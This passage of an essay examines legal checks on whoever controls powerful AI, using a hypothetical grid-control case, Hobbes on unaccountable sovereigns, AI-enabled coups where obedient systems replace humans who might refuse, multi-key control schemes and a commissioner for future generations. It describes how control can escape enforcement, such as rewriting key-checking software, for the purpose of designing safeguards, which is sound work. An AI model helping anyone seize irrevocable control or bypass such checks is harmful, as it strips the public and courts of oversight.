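A customer would struggle to sue because California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private person to have lost money or property, and this customer's bills have gone down. The grid operator has a much better claim if its contract gives it the right to end the arrangement and take back control, since the plan would defeat that right. The attorney general could sue for public nuisance but would have to show that permanent private control of the grid is itself a danger to the public. A commissioner for future generations could bring the case only if a statute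 allowed it.

The case would go to a state court, perhaps in San Francisco. The judge could not stop the plan on the basis of the planetary trust alone, but she could rely on the contract or on a statute that forbids anyone to take irrevocable control of essential services. Under either one, she could order the company not to make the change, and to give the grid operator copies of the keys and enough instructions to run the system. If the operator were a party to the case, she could also order it to keep the old control room open in the meantime.

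The company's own engineers would normally carry out the order, because directors who defy a court can face fines or jail. If the directors refused in May, the sheriff could arrest them while the operator ran the grid from the old control room. By December, the control room would be closed and its staff gone. The sheriff could still seize the company's computers, but this would black out the state. The company's lawyers would not need to defy the judge, because they could argue that no one else could keep the hospitals running.

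### When nobody is stronger than the trustee

The court in this example at least has a sheriff whom the directors fear. A holder whose AI could defeat the police and the army might not fear anyone. In 1651, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued more generally that a sovereign could not be subject to the law, because that would require a judge with the power to punish him. The judge would then be the real sovereign and would need another judge above her, and so on without end.

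The history of trusteeship gives Hobbes some support. The United Nations urged Nauru's trustees to restore the island but could not force them to. But powerful people sometimes obey weaker institutions. In 1974 the US Supreme Court, which has no army, ordered President Nixon to hand over the tapes that ended his presidency, and he did. If he had refused, he would have risked losing the support of Congress and his own officials. The body stronger than the trustee can therefore consist of many much weaker people, as long as the trustee needs their cooperation.

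In the coups that Forethought warns about, obedient AI systems would replace the people who might refuse orders, so those seizing power would no longer need human cooperation. Any good reply to Hobbes has to include a way to prevent this, because no court could remedy it afterwards.

One reply is to bind AI holders now, while they still need chips, electricity, customers and official permission. OpenAI made its largest concessions in 2025 when it wanted the attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. But a promise made today will do little in 2040 if nobody can enforce it. Israel and Hungary show how easily people can remove a constraint on themselves once they find it inconvenient. Early rules will last better if they give other people the practical means to resist AI holders, such as a staffed control room or a copy of the keys.

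Another reply is to divide control among several trustees. Suppose that each keyholder has a 10% chance of agreeing to help a would-be dictator and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If the keyholders are independent of one another, the risks are as follows:

| Keys needed to change the system | Chance that a dictator gets enough keys | Chance that an urgent repair is blocked |
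| --- | --- | --- |
| The only key | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys out of five makes both dangers about twelve times less likely than relying on one person. Requiring all five almost rules out a dictator but makes the system hard to repair. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If one executive appoints all five and can dismiss them, the chance of a takeover may be close to 10% again. OpenAI's two boards, which share most of their members, have a similar weakness. The keys must also control the system in practice, since a holder who can rewrite the software that checks the keys can bypass the other holders.

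The broadest answer is to keep power dispersed among many companies and states, so that the others together can stop any one that tries to dominate them. This does not require a single body stronger than every trustee, but it does increase the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe. If each of ten holders independently had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.6%. Rivals may also cut corners to keep up, or form a cartel.

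Dividing power seems to be the best available protection against a single ruler. It does much less for people not yet born, because ten rivals who check one another may still all agree to a bargain that harms people living in 2150. Future generations would still need someone to speak for them, and people already alive would choose that representative.

### An enforcer chosen by the living

In Israel, the Speaker chose the commissioner from candidates recommended by a panel of three politicians and three academics, and could reappoint him after five years. A commissioner who wanted a second term had a reason not to annoy the Speaker. Hungary's parliament needed a two-thirds majority to choose its ombudsman, and reached one only after three failed rounds of voting. The two-thirds rule protects the office from control by one party, but not from a preference that all parties share.

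Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court-appointed representative of an unborn person may consider the "general benefit accruing to the living members" of that person's family. This makes sense for relatives, since a child may gain from being born into a family that isn't fighting over money. But if the same rule applied to humanity, an enforcer could approve a deal that gives living people cheap electricity in return for permanent private control of the grid.

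The living also decide much of what an enforcer works on, because only they can complain. One of the Hungarian office's successes concerned noise from a fibreboard factory in Mohács. The neighbours deserved help, but an office with many such cases has less time for harms that will begin in sixty years. An enforcer for later generations should therefore be free to choose cases, as Fülöp was, and have enough staff to look for them.

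Legislators could make the official who speaks for future generations more independent by giving him a single long term and a budget they cannot cut while he serves. But greater independence would also give him more power over people who never chose him. The Israeli politician who felt deprived of his role also complained, with some reason, that the commission mixed facts with moral judgements. Because nobody can consult people who are not yet born, an official who speaks for them may easily conclude that they want what he wants.

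The best answer is probably to limit what he can act on and what he can do about it. He could be allowed to delay an irreversible act for some months and challenge it in court, while a judge or legislature made the final decision. In the grid example, he could stop the company in May from making its control permanent. He would argue only that people in 2150 should be able to decide what to pay for electricity and who runs the grid, so he would not have to know what they will want.
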